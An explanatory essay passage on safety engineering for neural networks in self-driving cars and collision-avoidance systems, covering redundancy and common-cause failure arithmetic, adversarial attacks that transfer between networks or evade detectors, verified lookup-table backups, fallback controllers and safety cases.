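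According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), decomposition requires that each part be able to satisfy the original requirement and that the parts be sufficiently independent. A radar can detect a lorry ahead but can't read a speed limit, so it cannot serve as the redundant channel for sign recognition. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) notes that if the parts are not independent enough, both keep the original ASIL. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) adds that the method addresses systematic failures and was not intended to relax the requirements for random hardware failures.

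Adding more networks is therefore not enough to lower the ASIL. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) finds no accepted way to lower it except decomposition, so each redundant network may still need protection against systematic failures at the original ASIL.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

If two independent channels each fail dangerously with probability 10⁻⁴ in an hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁸.

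The beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced in 1975, allows for causes that disable both channels at once. If such causes account for a share β of each channel's failures, and p is the probability that one channel fails, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

If a tenth of the failures share a cause, this gives 10⁻⁵ + 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, or about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the probability for independent channels. A third channel would shrink the second term to about 7 × 10⁻¹³ but leave the first unchanged. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the model assumes a shared cause disables every channel, so changing the voting rule does not help either.

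| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Where the value comes from | Probability that both channels fail in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complete independence | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.5% | Lowest value from the IEC 61508 checklist, for logic units | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | Highest value from the checklist, for sensors and actuators | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20% | Field data on fire dampers | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests values of β between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier industry handbook. These values do not carry over to neural networks, but they show that engineers had overestimated how independent failures are, even for valves and gas detectors.

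The joint probability stays at 2 × 10⁻⁸ only if at most one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause. Tests could not feasibly show that shared causes are this rare, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave for ordinary software.

### Attacks that defeat several channels

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, a common property that exposes several parts to the root cause. For two networks that monitor the same road, an altered sign can be the root cause and similar training data the coupling factor.

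Separate development does not remove such factors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which programs written independently from one specification failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. A few types of mistake caused most of the joint failures. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes making networks diverse by using different kinds of model and different training data. But the altered digits that Szegedy and colleagues made for one network often also fooled a second network trained on different images.

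Such transfer can matter more than the robustness of either network. Attacks fool the 2024 CIFAR-10 record holder on 26.3% of test images. Two equally robust networks with independent failures would both be wrong on 6.9% of attacked images, within the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in ten demands. The pair would exceed that limit if the second network failed on more than 38% of the images that fooled the first. More than a quarter of the record holder's failures were on images that people could no longer match to the original label after the attack, and another network would probably fail on most of those too.

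The pair also needs a safe response for when the networks disagree. If each network misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images and their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 12% of those images.

Measured transfer rates vary widely. The sticker attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt worked far less often on commercial cars than on unfamiliar research networks. An attacker who has both networks does not need transfer, because a gradient attack can raise the sum of their losses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks could defeat three combinations of defences with small changes to the image. A value of β estimated from ordinary errors, or from attacks on one network at a time, can therefore be far too low.

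Researchers are still working out how to measure these dependencies. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes new metrics for groups of object detectors, and *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) limits its findings to the models and datasets it examined.

Using different sensors gives more independence than using different networks, since a printed sticker has no effect on a radar. But some attacks affect several sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues optimised the shape of a solid object so that driving software failed to detect it with either a camera or a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They report a success rate above 90% on open-source systems that combine the two sensors, and a collision in every simulated run with one of those systems. An attacker who can only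 print stickers could not do this, so whether two sensors are independent can depend on the threat model.

### Collision avoidance with few inputs

A network with only a few inputs allows much stronger guarantees. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of impending collisions between aircraft and advise manoeuvres. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in tables. Even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, needs more than 2 GB, but current avionics computers have a few hundred megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables.

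In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The 2026 verification competition still used these networks, and α,β-CROWN settled every instance. Each proof covers every combination of inputs in a continuous region, but the properties describe only selected situations, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in others.

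Christensen and colleagues aim for complete agreement with the table instead. Their Safety Net combines networks with a small backup table, and they tested it on simplified open-source versions of ACAS X. They divided the possible situations into a grid, trained networks on all the grid points, and compared each network's advice with the original table at every point. Wherever the network was wrong, they stored the correct advice in the backup table. In operation, the system looks in the backup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

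| System | Networks | Grid points per network | Share the networks get right | Size of the Safety Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (turn left or right) | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical (climb or descend) | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system is right at all of the roughly 800,000 grid points where the vertical networks are wrong. Even a system with a very poor network would comply if it had a larger backup table. A system can therefore meet the requirement without each component meeting it alone.

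The reported saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their Safety Nets with the 4 GiB needed for a full table, but their simplified grids have only about 2.2 million and 36 million points. A plain array with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the Safety Nets take. Compression could save memory in the full ACAS X systems, which have far more situations, but the experiment doesn't show that.

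The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest one, and the horizontal grid has 41 values for bearing, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. A situation between two points gets the advice for one of them, which may not be the best advice for it. For an earlier Safety Net, Damour and colleagues (2021) proved agreement over continuous boxes instead of points, but only for a single time to closest approach and fixed aircraft speeds. Neither approach shows that the original table is right. If an attacker transmits a false position for the other aircraft, the system will give advice that is correct for that false position.

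This method does not work for camera images, for two reasons. First, the grid would be too large to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images, and the permitted changes to a single image at 8/255 number up to 10³⁷⁸⁰. Second, there is no table of correct answers to compare with. A formula defines the best advice for collision avoidance, but nobody has a formula that determines whether an arbitrary array of pixels shows a pedestrian, and if someone had one, the car could use it instead of the network.

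### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a network's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response if they look wrong. The error-detection methods in ISO 26262 include range checks and plausibility checks, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* finds that such mechanisms can generally work for networks as well as for ordinary code. For example, a monitor can reject an output in which a pedestrian two metres ahead vanishes from one frame to the next.

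Many researchers have tried to build monitors that recognise adversarial examples. If attacks fooled a network on 26.3% of images and a monitor caught 99% of those errors, only 0.26% would get through. But an attacker can also optimise against the monitor. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues looked for changes that fooled the network without making the monitor more likely to flag the image. Against four leading monitors, their attacks reduced the networks' accuracy to 0% with a 0% detection rate. Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten earlier monitors in 2017. A detection rate therefore can't support a worst-case claim if it was measured only on attacks that weren't designed to evade the monitor.

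False alarms also limit how sensitive a monitor can be. At 30 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of frames would raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour. A monitor that accepts only certified predictions carries a guarantee, but it would reject so many ordinary images that the backup system would be in use much of the time.

### Fallback controllers and restricted conditions

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond safely, as a saw can by stopping. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that ISO 26262 mostly assumes a system is safe once a faulty function is switched off, which is untrue of a self-driving car because it must keep steering. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) shows that the standard's recommendations reflect the stakes. For handling software errors, the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy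 at ASIL D, recommends it less strongly at ASIL C, and makes no such recommendation at lower levels.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complicated controller runs the machine as long as a simple, well-verified controller could still take over safely. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s², and takes half a second to react. It travels 10 metres before it starts braking and another 25 before it stops. If the fallback controller brakes whenever a radar detects an obstacle within 35 metres, plus a margin, the car will stop in time whatever its camera network outputs.

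This reasoning is easy to check, but it depends on the brakes, the road and the radar. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 60 metres to stop. If the fallback uses the same camera network to find obstacles, an attack can disable both controllers. An attacker can also trigger the fallback, and braking hard on a motorway for no reason is dangerous.

Restricting where a system operates makes it easier for the fallback to work. At 5 metres a second on a dry road, the same car stops in about 4 metres. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* gives the example of limiting autonomous vehicles to sunny, dry places instead of snowy ones. That limit reduces natural hazards but does little against attackers, who can put up a sticker in any weather. A fenced site with controlled access would give attackers fewer opportunities, so a developer could justify a narrower threat model.

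### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case divides its main claim about the system into smaller claims and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Developers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Christensen and colleagues describe such a case for an earlier ACAS Xu system with a network and a backup table. The table is the specification, so exact agreement with it counts as complete verification.

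A case for a car with a camera network needs more assumptions. Suppose the claim is that a car under attack fails to stop for an obstacle at most once in 10,000 encounters. The attack makes the network miss the obstacle in 25% of encounters. The radar misses it in one of 10,000, independently of the camera, and the brakes fail in one of 100,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how much each assumption matters:

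| Assumption changed | Failures per 10,000 attacked encounters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| The attack fools the network half as often | 0.23 |
| The attack fools the network every time | 1.1 |
| The brakes fail ten times as often | 1.3 |
| In 1% of the encounters where the network fails, the attack also hides the obstacle from the radar | 25 |

If the radar is independent, the car almost meets the limit even with a network that attacks always fool. If the attack also defeats the radar in one of a hundred such cases, the car exceeds the limit by a factor of 25, and making the network twice as robust would still leave it above the limit by a factor of more than 12. Safety in this case therefore depends mostly on whether the channels stay independent under attack, and a developer might improve it more by testing that assumption than by raising the network's robust accuracy.

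Testers would have to attack the complete system and try to defeat both sensors at once, because separate tests of the camera and the radar cannot supply the evidence. Even then, the result would support the limit only for attacks like those they tried. A physical argument can cover more attacks. If the threat model allows only printed patterns, and print does not change a radar echo, no pattern will hide the obstacle from the radar. The safety case then depends on whether real attackers will use only printed patterns.
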